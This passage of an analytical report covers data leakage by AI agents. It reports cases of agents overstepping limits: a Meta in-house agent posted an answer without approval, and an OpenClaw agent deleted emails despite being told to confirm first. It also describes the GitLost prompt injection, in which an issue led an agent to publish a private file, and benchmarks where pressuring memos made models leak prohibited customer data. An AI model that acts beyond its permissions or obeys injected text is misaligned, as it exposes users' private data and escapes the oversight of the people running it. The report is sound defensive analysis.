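| What starts the agent | A request from the user | An event, such as the assignment of an issue |
| Access to private repositories | Comes with the user's account | Requires an extra credential |
| How the agent publishes | Opens a pull request directly | Proposes a comment that separate software posts |
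| Human check | Confirmation of each tool call, unless the user turns it off | None in the tested workflow |

The newer design handles credentials and controls writing more safely, but it runs without a user present. User oversight was a weak safeguard in 2025. Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* nevertheless reports that careful checking of each action would have prevented the attack, but the GitLost workflow had no user to do that checking.

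The lethal trifecta was present in both attacks. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi distinguishes GitLost from earlier prompt injections because it manipulated what an agent did with its permissions rather than what a model said. However, the 2025 attack had already manipulated an agent in this way.

In August 2025, GitHub announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This protection blocks a damaging kind of leak, but a scanner that looks for credentials would not detect salaries or private documentation.

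### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

Noma presented GitLost as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Several developers replied, on Noma's test issue and on the forum Hacker News, that the researchers had caused the problem themselves. The researchers had manually created a credential, called a personal access token, that could read a private repository, and had given it to an agent that answered public questions. One commenter compared this to running strangers' code in an automated job that holds secrets, which GitHub also permits and which also causes leaks.

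The default settings support the developers. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* answers "Not by default" to the question of whether a workflow can read other repositories. More precisely, a workflow can by default read its own repository and all public ones. To read another private repository, it needs a personal access token or a GitHub App, which is a separately registered identity with its own permissions. Unless someone had given it such a credential, a workflow could not have read Noma's private file, however well the attacker worded the issue.

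Other defaults also make the attack harder. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices* for these workflows, only people with write access or higher can start a run by default. That doesn't help much when an employee starts the run by assigning the issue, because the check applies to the employee and not to the author of the text. A stronger default is the integrity filter that GitHub applies to public repositories. It removes issues and comments from the results of the agent's GitHub tools unless their author is an owner, member or collaborator, or someone has marked the issue or comment as trusted.

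That filter should have kept a stranger's issue from the model, and mcp.directory lists it among the defences that were active in Noma's test. Levi does not explain how the issue got past it. Perhaps the account that opened it belonged to the test organisation and counted as trusted, or the workflow passed the text to the model without going through the filtered tools. If the account was trusted, the demonstration would not prove that a stranger could succeed against the default settings. It would still apply to teams that turn the filter off so that an agent can help the public. In its guidance on an earlier form of the filter, GitHub listed labelling and routing strangers' issues as a safe reason to turn it off.

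The case against GitHub is stronger when a team needs to read a second private repository. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes a setting that limits which repositories the agent can read, but if the team leaves it out, the agent can read everything the token can. GitHub's instructions for creating the token include an "All repositories" option as well as the option to select specific ones. If the team stores the token under a reserved name, the workflow will use it even if the workflow file doesn't mention it. The settings at the top of Noma's file list only read access and don't mention a token, so a colleague reviewing them would have seen no sign that the agent could read other private repositories.

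The combination of settings was not unusual either. One of the examples in *Cross-Repository Operations* reads from several repositories with an added token and writes the results back as a comment. The page doesn't warn against doing this where the comment will be public. The developers are right that GitHub advises teams to give tokens the minimum access, but that advice doesn't cover how two approved permissions become dangerous together when a stranger can supply the agent's instructions.

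GitHub's response is hard to establish. SiliconANGLE reported that Noma published its findings with GitHub's knowledge. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub did not answer questions from the news site The Register and had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation. At the end of July, Callahan (2026) wrote in *GitLost* that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but had issued no advisory, public statement or CVE number. GitHub may have added the warning between the two reports, but a post-disclosure copy of *Cross-Repository Operations* doesn't contain it.

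On this evidence, the customer chose the token, and "critical vulnerability" overstates what Noma found in the product as GitHub ships it. But "misconfiguration" is too lenient on GitHub. In March, its engineers had named public comments as a way for a deceived agent to leak secrets, and had promised controls based on whether a repository was public or private. GitHub's software had data showing that the issue was public and the file was private, but it still published the file. Nobody has counted how many organisations run a workflow with all three settings, so the practical importance of the dispute is unknown.

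### Which single change would have stopped it?

Limiting the agent to one repository would have been the surest way to stop the leak. The private file would never have entered the model's context window, so neither the wording of the issue nor the model's response to it would have mattered. The change takes one setting, and a workflow that answers questions about its own code would lose almost nothing. A slightly looser setting that let the agent read any public repository would have worked equally well, because the agent could then have fetched only repository content that was already public. In 2025, Invariant Labs recommended a similar rule that limits an agent to one repository per session.

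Some workflows need an agent that can access several repositories. In *Automating cross-repo documentation with GitHub Agentic Workflows*, GitHub describes a team of ten whose agent turns finished changes in a product into proposed changes to its documentation. Limiting such an agent to a list of the repositories it needs is safer than giving it access to the whole organisation, but any private repository on the list remains exposed if the agent also reads text from strangers and publishes its answers.

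Preventing the agent from commenting publicly would also have stopped this leak, since a comment was the only thing it could publish. The agent could have written its answer to a private repository for staff to use. But the person who opened the issue would then have had to wait for an employee to reply, and replying was what the workflow was for. The restriction would also have to cover every other public output. Invariant Labs' attack used a pull request, and Noma linked to its test run as public evidence, which suggests that the run's records need checking too.

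Requiring a person to approve the comment would probably have prevented the leak in Noma's test, because the reply named the private repository and quoted its file. A reviewer would be less likely to notice a paraphrase of a private design document in the middle of a long, useful answer, because the comment doesn't show where each sentence came from. GitHub supports approval steps, and its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* includes a mode that previews actions without carrying them out. Approval also takes time. If a project receives 40 issues a day and each reply takes two minutes to check, checking takes 80 minutes a day, and the people who opened the issues wait for answers that the agent could have given at once. Reviewers under that load may start approving everything, as users did with Claude Desktop.

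Each of these changes either removes part of the lethal trifecta or adds human approval, the same reasoning behind Meta's Rule of Two. For the workflow Noma tested, the read limit is the best choice because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement and still lets the agent reply.

A Hacker News commenter quoted by mcp.directory proposed a more general version of that limit, in which an agent never has permissions that the person it is serving lacks. Someone who could not open the private repository would then be unable to get its contents by asking the agent. Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler worked on the same principle. The commenter's rule would let the agent use private code to answer an employee's question but not a stranger's, provided that the software identifies who wrote the issue, not just who assigned it.

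## Leaks without an attacker

An agent limited to the permissions of the person it serves, as the Hacker News commenter proposed, could still leak data. In the courier example, an agent that disclosed the disputed payment would be using only permissions the manager has, and no attacker would be involved.

### Permission to read and permission to pass on

Permission to read a record is not enough to permit passing it on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines permission for a transfer in terms of five things: the item of data, its source, the purpose of the task, the destination, and the field of the tool call that carries the data. Changing any one of them can change whether the transfer is allowed. The shop may give a customer's address to the courier for a delivery, but not to an advertising firm. It may give the courier a phone number as a contact detail, but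 perhaps not in a field that is printed on the outside of the parcel.

This approach comes from contextual privacy, which means judging a flow of information by whether it is appropriate to its setting, not only by whether the information is secret. Most agents have no component that checks this. OAuth scopes don't cover it, and a tool's schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts, only defines the correct form of a call. The model therefore determines which values to send. The user may have no chance to correct a mistake, because many applications show only the agent's reply or a short summary of the action, not the values in the call.

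### Five models and a form with room for personal details

Dong and colleagues tested how models handle this decision. In each session, a model had to prepare a tool call with background for a product offer. Its prompt contained four facts about an invented customer (age, gender, income bracket and occupation), and the call had fields where all four would fit. The benchmark's rules prohibited sending any of these facts.

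The researchers varied how strongly the surrounding text pressed for the data, using six levels. At the lowest level, the form just had empty slots. At the second, a memo asked for age information, preferably an age bracket rather than an exact age. The third level made the details mandatory, the fourth made omitting them grounds for blocking the launch, and the fifth added the threat of a failed audit. At the top level, a supposed compliance lead ordered the model to fill in the fields even if another instruction prohibited it.

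The privacy policy in the prompt also varied. Some sessions had no visible policy, and others had a general rule to minimise data. A stricter version named the four fields and prohibited sending them without authorisation. The strictest tied authorisation to the purpose and destination, and ranked the policy above any memo or claim of authority. Each of the five models ran one session for every combination, for a total of 120. For each model and policy, the table shows how many of the six sessions had at least one prohibited value in the tool call.

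| Model | No visible policy | Minimise data | Four fields prohibited | Policy ranked above memos | All 24 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 (62.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 (75.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 (45.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 (20.8%) |
| All models | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 60 of 120 (50.0%) |

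The 60 leaking sessions disclosed 195 protected values, an average of 3.25 out of a possible four per session. When a model leaked anything, it usually leaked most of the profile.

The strictest written policy cut the leak rate from 66.7% to 26.7%. Neither DeepSeek model leaked under it, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of their 18 sessions, and Sonnet 4.6 leaked as often as it had with no policy. A company that tested its policy on one model could therefore get a very different result after switching to another.

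These samples are too small to rank the models. A model that leaked one time in ten would still get through twelve sessions without a leak about 28% of the time, so the two zeros for DeepSeek are weak evidence that the strictest policy is safe. Haiku's low rate is also doubtful, because the scoring software could extract a tool call from only 14 of its 24 replies and counted the other ten as not leaking. Of the 14 readable replies, 5 (36%) leaked.

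The memo also makes the study harder to use as evidence about leaks without an attacker. Dong and colleagues treat it as text that an attacker has influenced, although a colleague who misunderstood the rules could write much the same thing. Only the lowest pressure level has no memo, and the paper doesn't break down leaks by pressure level. However, the table shows that each of the two DeepSeek models leaked in all six of its sessions without a visible policy, including one without a memo. In those two sessions without a policy or memo, nobody had pressed for the data or told the model to withhold it, but the model still filled the empty slots.

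A follow-up experiment looked for a subtler leak, in which a model uses a customer's income to choose another value, such as a product tier, without writing the income down. In 60 runs with three different incomes and a policy that prohibited using them, the two DeepSeek models always chose the standard tier and never copied the figure. When the policy allowed income to determine the tier, they chose the correct tier in all 30 runs, so the test could have detected the effect. The follow-up prompt also gave the models something acceptable to write for income, a statement that its use was not authorised. This may have helped, but the experiment did not test it.

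Reading the model's explanations would not have reliably caught the leaks. The researchers searched the replies for language about making an exception to the policy and found none in the 26 sessions where a DeepSeek model leaked. A monitor has to inspect the tool call itself to detect those leaks.

The setting was artificial, with one task, one form and invented customers. The software captured each tool call without sending it anywhere, whereas a real host might have blocked the call. The model also received the task, policy, customer details and memo as one labelled block of text. Products usually put their policy in a separate system prompt, which developers train models to give more weight, so a real policy might work better. The study therefore shows that models can break an explicit privacy rule while filling in a routine form, but not how often they do so at work.

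### How AgentRaft finds data the task did not need

AgentRaft, which Lin and colleagues first released in March 2026, tests agents without any memo or hostile text. In one example, a user asked Pokee, a commercial agent, to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment from a transaction record. The file-reading tool returned the whole record, and Pokee emailed the auditor the card number and security code as well.

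To call this a leak, AgentRaft needs a definition of "too much". It compares the data that reached a third party with the data the user meant to send and the data the task could not do without:

over-exposed data = data sent − (data intended ∪ data necessary)

The symbol ∪ means that data in either group is allowed. In the Pokee example, the date and amount were intended. If the auditor could not have identified the payment without a reference number, that number would have been necessary even though the user never mentioned it. The card number and security code were neither intended nor necessary. Only data that the agent retrieved from the user's own sources counts. Data that moves only between the user's own tools doesn't count as exposed, because no third party can see it.

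AgentRaft first looks for chains of functions that run from one that reads user data to one that sends data to someone else. It compares the output of each function with the inputs of the others, discards pairs whose data types don't fit, and has a language model remove pairs that make no sense together. It then joins the remaining pairs into chains.

For each chain, AgentRaft then writes five plausible user requests. Before writing each request, it divides the fields of a test file into those the user will ask to send and those the user won't. This division records exactly what the imaginary user intended to send, which an observer of a real conversation could only guess.

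While the agent carries out the request, AgentRaft records the data at the reading function, the sending function and any function in between. A language model matches the outgoing content to the original fields, because a search for exact copies would miss fields that the agent had reworded or merged. For every extra field that was sent, three models vote on whether the task could have been completed without it, so a field that is merely relevant doesn't count as necessary. On 263 fields from the office scenario, voting reduced the number of errors to 7, from between 30 and 38 for each model alone.

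Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from MCP.so, a public directory, and used them to design four test agents for office work, software development, social media and data analysis. The agents had 233 functions and ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AgentRaft flagged 319 of the 474 chains, and human reviewers confirmed 295 of them. In those 295 chains, 62% of the total, at least one of five ordinary requests led the agent to send a third party data it should have withheld.

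The researchers also measured errors at each stage.

| Stage | Checked against | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding links between functions | 720 links identified by human annotators | 67 missed, 42 false |
| Making the agent follow a chain | 2,370 generated requests | 163 failed |
| Judging individual fields | 629 over-exposed and 332 necessary fields | 11 missed, 16 wrongly flagged |
| Reporting leaking chains | 319 flagged chains | 24 false alarms |

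The last row gives a precision of 92.48%, but nobody knows how many leaking chains AgentRaft missed. Lin and colleagues decline to estimate this, because users can phrase requests in endless ways and an agent may behave differently each time. They report that 150 requests covered 98.68% of leaking chains, but this refers to 75 of the 76 chains that AgentRaft had already found in the office scenario, so it measures efficiency, not completeness. Undirected testing, which used requests written without the map of functions, found fewer than a fifth of the same chains even after 300 attempts. This suggests that a company testing its agent casually would miss most of them.

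### The same model in five products

The researchers then ran the same chains through five agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes. They gave each agent the same simulated tools and replaced its usual model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so any differences would come mainly from the software around the model. AgentRaft found over-exposure in 759 (32.48%) of the 2,337 tests in which the agent followed the intended chain. Reviewers checked only some of these, but if false alarms were as common as in the earlier test, the true number would be about 700.

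Software design made a large difference. Claude Code sent too much in 11.67% of individual runs and Codex in 33.60%, although both used the same model. The researchers' own test agents leaked on 62% of chains, nearly twice the rate of the five products. Lin and colleagues suggest that leakage depends partly on how much retrieved material a product keeps, summarises or forwards to the next tool.

The leak rate also varied with the kind of work, from 41.83% of runs in the social media scenario to 4.70% in data analysis across the five products. In the runs that leaked, about four-fifths of the fields sent were ones the recipient should not have received, including passwords and customers' personal details in bulk.

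None of these percentages estimates how often the products leak in practice. Claude Code and Codex normally run on their makers' own models. AgentRaft also wrote its requests to push data along particular chains, and the researchers had filled the test files with private details. Many real requests involve no third party. Still, the results are better evidence of leaks without an attacker than the Claws study is, because the requests were ordinary, nobody pressed for extra data, and over-exposure appeared in every product and every kind of work.

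### Asana: a bug in the server

In the experiments, the model chose what to send, but a fault at Asana in 2025 exposed data before any model made a choice. Asana makes project-planning software, and on 1 May 2025 it released an MCP server that let customers query their projects through assistants such as ChatGPT. A bug in the server could show a user data from other companies. UpGuard (2025), a security firm that published parts of Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug had probably been there since the release and that Asana said no hack was involved.

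SANS NewsBites, a newsletter for security professionals, attributes the fault to a logic error that left access control incomplete. Permissions still limited the types of data a user could see, but the server did not reliably separate different customers' data. Unlike in the courier example, the check at the source failed. MCP's isolation between servers could not help, because all the data was inside one server.

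Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, after the data had been open for almost five weeks. It took the server offline and corrected the code, but did not notify customers until 16 June. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the number of affected customers at roughly 1,000, out of more than 130,000 paying customers. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server, so the figure probably counts all customers whose data could have leaked, whether or not it did.

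UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data. Asana nevertheless asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, which suggests that it could not rule this out. AI makes such a review harder. An employee will probably notice an unfamiliar company's project on a web page, but may miss three of its tasks in an assistant's summary of forty, and that summary may already be in an email or a report. SANS and TechRadar advised customers to check their AI-generated summaries as well as their access logs.

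### Meta: an engineer who followed an agent's advice

In March 2026, Meta employees gained access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. According to The Information, which first reported the story from internal messages and an incident report, the incident began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

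The answer was wrong, and an employee acted on it. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) identifies the employee as the person who had asked the question. The change left the data open to unauthorised engineers for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. No public account explains what the agent recommended or which setting the employee changed.

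Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company found no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. This lack of evidence is more reassuring than after a public leak, because the people who could see the data were employees using systems that Meta controls. But Meta has not described what it checked.

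Several news reports called the agent "rogue". Meta's spokesperson disputed this in a statement to The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). The spokesperson said that the agent only answered a question, that a notice marked the answer as automated, and that the employee could have avoided the incident by making other checks. The statement is right that the agent did not change anyone's access, but the agent did act without permission by publishing its answer. Only the engineer who had consulted the agent was supposed to see it.

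Requiring approval before posting would have given that engineer a chance to spot the error, though the engineer might have posted the answer anyway. Telling an agent to ask first is also a weaker safeguard than a posting tool that cannot run without approval. In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting on her mailbox.

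In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, says the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. Narrowing the agent's permissions to read data would therefore have achieved little. The employee who followed the advice was able to expose the data, and Meta's systems let the change take effect. Privacy Guides reports that other security problems made the incident more severe, so bad advice and misplaced trust do not fully explain it.

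### Would a careful person have leaked the data?

One way to separate these causes is to ask whether a careful person in the agent's place would have caused the same leak. At Asana, the person would have sent the same request and received the same data belonging to another customer, so the fault was a software bug. Engineers can reproduce such a bug with two test accounts, and one server fix removes it for every user and every model. They could also have found it before release by requesting one customer's data from another customer's account.

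A careful person would have copied only the date and amount from the payment record. The software worked as designed, but the model misjudged what to send. One successful test is weak evidence against this kind of failure, because the same agent may handle one request properly and overshare on the next. Better instructions reduce such failures, as the Claws study found, but a dependable limit needs software outside the model that checks what data is about to leave and where it came from. A simpler measure is a tool that returns only the requested fields, so that the model never receives a card number it could forward.

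The Meta case is harder to classify. A human colleague could also have given wrong advice, as Meta's spokesperson pointed out, but would probably not have published an answer meant for someone else. The agent's mistakes led to an exposure only when an employee followed its advice. Labelling the answer as automated did not prevent that, because the label showed who had written the advice but not whether it was correct. Requiring a second engineer to approve any change that widens access to user data would have been a better safeguard, and it would work equally well against bad advice from a person.

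## Connectors that gained permissions after approval

An administrator who approves a connector sees the tools and permissions it has at the time. Its developer can later add tools, reword the descriptions the model uses to choose between them, or request access to more data. This permission drift can turn a connector that only reads files into one that also shares or deletes them.

The most detailed count of such changes is in *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* by PromptArmor, a security company that sells monitoring of AI products. PromptArmor tracked the connectors offered in Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of 2,517 (37%) changed in some way.

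### What changed in six weeks

The table lists the main kinds of change. Some overlap, since the first writing tool on a read-only connector is also a new tool.

| Change | Number | What it can alter | Must the user consent again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool on an existing connector | 1,686 tools | What the agent can do | Only if the token lacks a scope the tool needs |
| Rewritten tool description | 1,127 descriptions | When the model calls the tool | No |
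| Changed inputs | 664 tools | Which data the model supplies | No |
| New instructions to the model | 283 connectors | How the model behaves, even with other connectors | No |
| New OAuth scope | 86 scopes | What a token permits at the service | Yes |
| New server address | 50 connectors | Where data goes and which tools are available | In Claude, yes |
| Writing tools on a read-only connector | 21 connectors | Whether the agent can write to the service | Only if the token lacks a scope the tool needs |
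| Tool relabelled from read-only to writing | 12 tools | The tool's abilities, or only its label | Only if the token lacks a scope the tool needs |

The rate in PromptArmor's title, one change every nine minutes, is an average across all the connectors studied. It implies about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or one per connector every 16 days, but most connectors did not change. Connectors from 18 vendors account for 1,898 changes, led by Datadog with 310. The 37% share of connectors that changed may be too low for a full six weeks. Claude and ChatGPT together offered 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so the 2,517 connectors studied must include many that launched during the study and had less time to change.

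A new tool matters most when it lets the agent write to a service it could previously only read. The agent described earlier, with six sources and five destinations, had 30 possible routes. If its calendar connector gains a tool for sending invitations, the calendar becomes a sixth destination and the number of routes rises to 36, although nobody has approved a new connection. PromptArmor found 16 ChatGPT connectors and 5 Claude connectors that went from read-only to having write access, less than 1% of the total.

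Models use descriptions to decide which tool to call, so a new description can change how often a tool is used without adding any permission. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer wanted to reword some descriptions so that ChatGPT would recognise the tools more easily. This is ordinary product work, but if it succeeds, data from more conversations will reach that developer's server. A tool can also receive more data when it gains new inputs. PromptArmor gives the example of a tool that first took only an email address and now also takes a name, address and phone number. In the Claws study, models often filled such fields because they were there.

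A connector's instructions can affect more than its own tools, because they enter the context window with everything else. The instructions for a connector called Aleph direct the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor notes that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with. Most connectors, though, use instructions only to help the model use their tools well. OpenAI caused much of the sudden growth. Its *Plugin UI changelog* records that ChatGPT began reading these instructions in May 2026, and some servers may have been sending the same text before then, with no effect.

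Other entries in the table may also describe no new ability. If a tool's label changed from read-only to writing, the developer may have been correcting a label that was wrong all along. Anthropic calls a new server address a routine change. Existing connections in Claude keep using the old address until the user removes the connector, adds it again and signs in. PromptArmor's study counted changes but did not measure harm, and it reports no leak that resulted from a change.

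### Dropbox: from 8 tools to 24

Dropbox's connector had 8 tools when the study began in mid-May and 24 when it ended six weeks later. The number that could write rose from 3 to 10, and the number marked destructive rose from 0 to 4. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* applies that label to tools with irreversible effects, such as deleting or overwriting a file. An administrator who approved the connector in mid-May had therefore approved only three tools that could write and none marked destructive.

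The agent could already read from Dropbox and write to it, so these tools added ways to use existing routes but did not open a route to a new system. If the agent also had four tools for reading a mailbox, the number of ways to pair one of them with a Dropbox-writing tool rose from 4 × 3 = 12 to 4 × 10 = 40. Not all 40 pairs could move an email into Dropbox, since a tool that deletes files can't store an email, but deleting files can also do damage.

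Anthropic's *Dropbox* page lists the tools in Claude's version of the connector, which can copy, move and delete files and create shared links. Shared links matter most for leaks. According to the software company Elastic, a Dropbox link works only for team members by default, but the tool can also create one that works for anyone. An agent could give someone a whole file by putting such a link in a message, and a filter that searched the message for private text would find only a web address.

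The connector's listed scopes rose from zero to eight, but its actual permissions probably grew by less. It already had three write tools at the start, which could not have worked without permission from Dropbox, so it most likely needed scopes that it did not list. Listing scopes can even reduce access, because Claude otherwise uses the authorization server's published scopes, which Anthropic says may be broader than necessary.

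The 86 new scopes are also concentrated in a few connectors. Slack's went from 1 scope to 34, and the connector for Brex, which provides business credit cards, added 16. Together with Dropbox's eight, that makes 57, or two-thirds.

### When users have to consent again

An OAuth token keeps the scope that the user approved. Dropbox explains in its developer guide that enabling another scope on an application does not add it to permissions users have already granted. Zapier, which makes software for linking applications, tells developers that users must reconnect their accounts before they can use an action that needs a new scope. When Slack's connector began listing 33 more scopes, existing users' tokens should not have gained them.

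But one scope can cover many tools. Permission to change files, for example, may cover uploading, moving and deleting them. If a token already includes that permission, a new deletion tool works immediately, because Dropbox checks the token's permissions, not which tools existed when the user approved them. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that MCP's procedure for obtaining further consent applies only when a scope is missing.

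In March 2026, the customer TAEFADMIN reported on Dropbox's user forum, in *Does the hosted MCP server at mcp.dropbox.com expose any file write tools*, that the permission to write files was already ticked although Claude could only read them. If the customer's token included that permission, only the lack of a writing tool prevented Claude from changing files. Once Dropbox added such a tool, Claude could have used it without asking for consent again.

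Anthropic lets a company authorise certain connectors once for everyone, through the system that manages its staff logins, so some employees never see a consent screen.

OAuth does not cover descriptions, inputs or instructions, so the company that runs the agent has to do any checking of them. Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* told developers in July 2026 that they could change a connector's tools without resubmitting it and that there was no scheduled re-review. Claude would pick up the new tools the next time it connected. In December, Anthropic still did not require developers to resubmit, although its directory policy promises ongoing reviews.

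OpenAI used to be stricter about changes to approved tools. In jbrodriguez's *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer asked why a small change to a tool's description had not appeared in ChatGPT. The reply explained that ChatGPT used a reviewed copy of the tool definitions, and that any change needed a new version and another review. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* described daily scans of each server, with new and changed tools becoming available automatically if they passed automated checks.

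OpenAI had therefore probably reviewed and approved many of the ChatGPT changes that PromptArmor counted. Such reviews give customers some protection against mislabelled or malicious tools. But OpenAI cannot know whether a particular company wants an agent to delete its files, and the company's administrator may not know that there is a decision to make.

### AI services behind the connector

An administrator may also not know which companies receive the data. In *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors then available for Claude and judged that 189 of them (39%) had at least one tool that was "highly likely" to call another AI service. Such tools made up about 5% of the total (386 of 7,517) and mostly generate content, search by meaning or summarise documents. These figures are estimates, not counts of observed calls.

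PromptArmor's example is a Zoom tool that searches meetings to answer ordinary questions. Zoom may pass the question to any of twelve outside companies that process data for it, and may use any of ten families of AI models to answer. A company that uses Zoom may already have accepted this for its meeting recordings, but an agent's question can also contain data from other systems. If the online shop's agent searched for meetings about a customer's disputed payment, details from the customer database could reach an outside company that nobody at the shop had considered when approving Zoom. An administrator would also probably see the tool as read-only, since it changes nothing in Zoom.

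Each extra company may store the data in another country, keep it for longer or use it to train models. Settings in Claude don't prevent this. A customer can require Claude to process data in the United States, but Anthropic warns that this setting does not apply to connected services. A connector's developer can also replace the AI model behind a tool without changing the tool's name, description or inputs, so monitoring the connector for changes would not reveal the switch.

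Still, a second AI service is not necessarily a new recipient of the data. Some developers may run the model themselves, and others may use a provider that the customer has already approved. The 189 connectors are therefore cases to investigate, and the most useful question is which companies receive the text that the agent sends.

### What employees report about unapproved access

PromptArmor's studies describe only what connectors offer. 1Password, which sells password managers and access controls for AI agents, asked employees what agents do with them inside companies. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that agents "are accessing unapproved data at 41% of organizations". The online survey, which ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026, covered 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security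 and half in software development or engineering.

Atwell also writes that agents access "roughly twice as much as they are approved to access". The figure comes from a chart comparing the types of data agents are allowed to access, such as personnel records or regulated data, with the types they can access in practice. It does not mean that agents read twice as many records. The article also describes the same finding both as data agents can reach and as data they use, which are different things.

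The answers are partly guesses, as Atwell acknowledges. Among all respondents, 71% said their company did not fully know which agents were using credentials, and a third of the IT and security staff had no idea how many agents or other automated accounts their company had. Unapproved access could therefore be more or less extensive than they think. The survey also does not separate permissions gained after approval from access that was too broad at the start. One respondent described an agent with overly broad permissions that took data from the wrong system, which led to inaccurate reports.

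In a survey that Zenity commissioned earlier in the year, 53% of organisations similarly reported scope violations by AI agents, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Zenity sells security for agents, and PromptArmor and 1Password also sell products that address the problems they measured, so all three gain if customers are worried. PromptArmor's counts are the easiest to test because others can track the same connectors, whereas outsiders can't check what employees at the surveyed companies believed about their agents.

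### Four ways to control changes

An administrator can lock the version of a connector so that changes don't take effect until someone approves them. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes this for servers that a company adds itself. ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of the approved tools and inputs. When an administrator refreshes the list, ChatGPT shows what has changed in existing tools and leaves new ones switched off. But it does not notify administrators about waiting updates. Because an incompatible change can make the tool fail, the first sign of an update may be an error message to an employee.

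Freezing the version also covers only the tool's definition. ChatGPT still sends each call to the developer's live server, and OpenAI warns developers that changes there take effect before a scan can find or approve them. The developer of a search tool could start storing every search without changing the tool's approved name or inputs. To freeze the code as well, a company would have to run its own copy of the server.

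Approving tools one by one gives finer control. In Claude, the owner of a company account can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and employees cannot loosen the setting. But this takes time. Claude's connectors had an average of 15.38 tools at the end of June, so a company with 20 connectors would have about 308 decisions to make. Administrators can save effort by choosing one setting for a whole connector, but Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* explains that this applies to every tool on it. When Anthropic added these settings to staff roles, it gave every existing custom role "Always allow" for all connectors, so the roles did not restrict connector use until someone changed them.

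For most companies, blocking new tools by default is probably the best first step. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes three choices for tools that appear after approval: enable them all, enable only read-only tools, or disable them all. Disabling them all takes one decision per connector and doesn't disrupt existing work. It would have blocked all the tools that Dropbox added until someone at the company asked for them, but it would not catch a change to a tool already in use.

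The option to enable only new reading tools can still let private data leak. A search tool sends its query to an outside service, and the query can contain private data, according to PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*. OpenAI has a separate label for tools that reach the public internet, including read-only ones, but administrators can choose only between reading and writing when they set the rule for new tools.

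In its training course for administrators, Anthropic advises most companies to start with read access and to have the person responsible for data risk approve any write access. If a connector gains writing tools later, it may be able to write without that approval. An owner can block Claude's whole category of writing and deleting tools, and the block should also cover tools added later if their developers label them correctly. In Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, employees must approve writing tools for each task unless the company changes the default.

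Asking for consent again after every change would soon become a nuisance. At the average rate in PromptArmor's study, a company with 20 connectors would receive about 53 requests in six weeks, more than one a day. People would probably start approving requests without reading them, as users of the GitHub connector did.

A company could instead ask an administrator to approve only new scopes (PromptArmor counted 86), read-only connectors that gain writing tools (21), tools relabelled as writing (12) and new destructive tools (196, counted only in ChatGPT). That makes 315 changes across 2,517 connectors, or on average two to three requests in six weeks for a company with 20 connectors. The real number could be higher, because widely used connectors such as Slack and Dropbox changed more than most, but an administrator could still examine each request properly. The administrator is also better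 placed than the employee to decide, because the danger of a new writing tool depends on what else the agent can read.

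## Drift and Context.ai: stolen tokens that kept working

Approving a connector also means trusting its developer to protect a token. A developer may keep the tokens of all its customers in one place, so a break-in at one small company can expose data at hundreds of others. This happened in August 2025 with Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, and again in spring 2026 with Context.ai, which made AI agents for office work. In both breaches, other services accepted the stolen tokens as if the real application were using them, so the attackers did not have to deceive a model.

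### Issuing, renewing and revoking a token

An OAuth connection usually starts with a consent screen. In Google's procedure for web applications, the application sends the user's browser to Google with a list of the scopes it wants. After the user approves some or all of them, Google gives the application a code, which the application exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.

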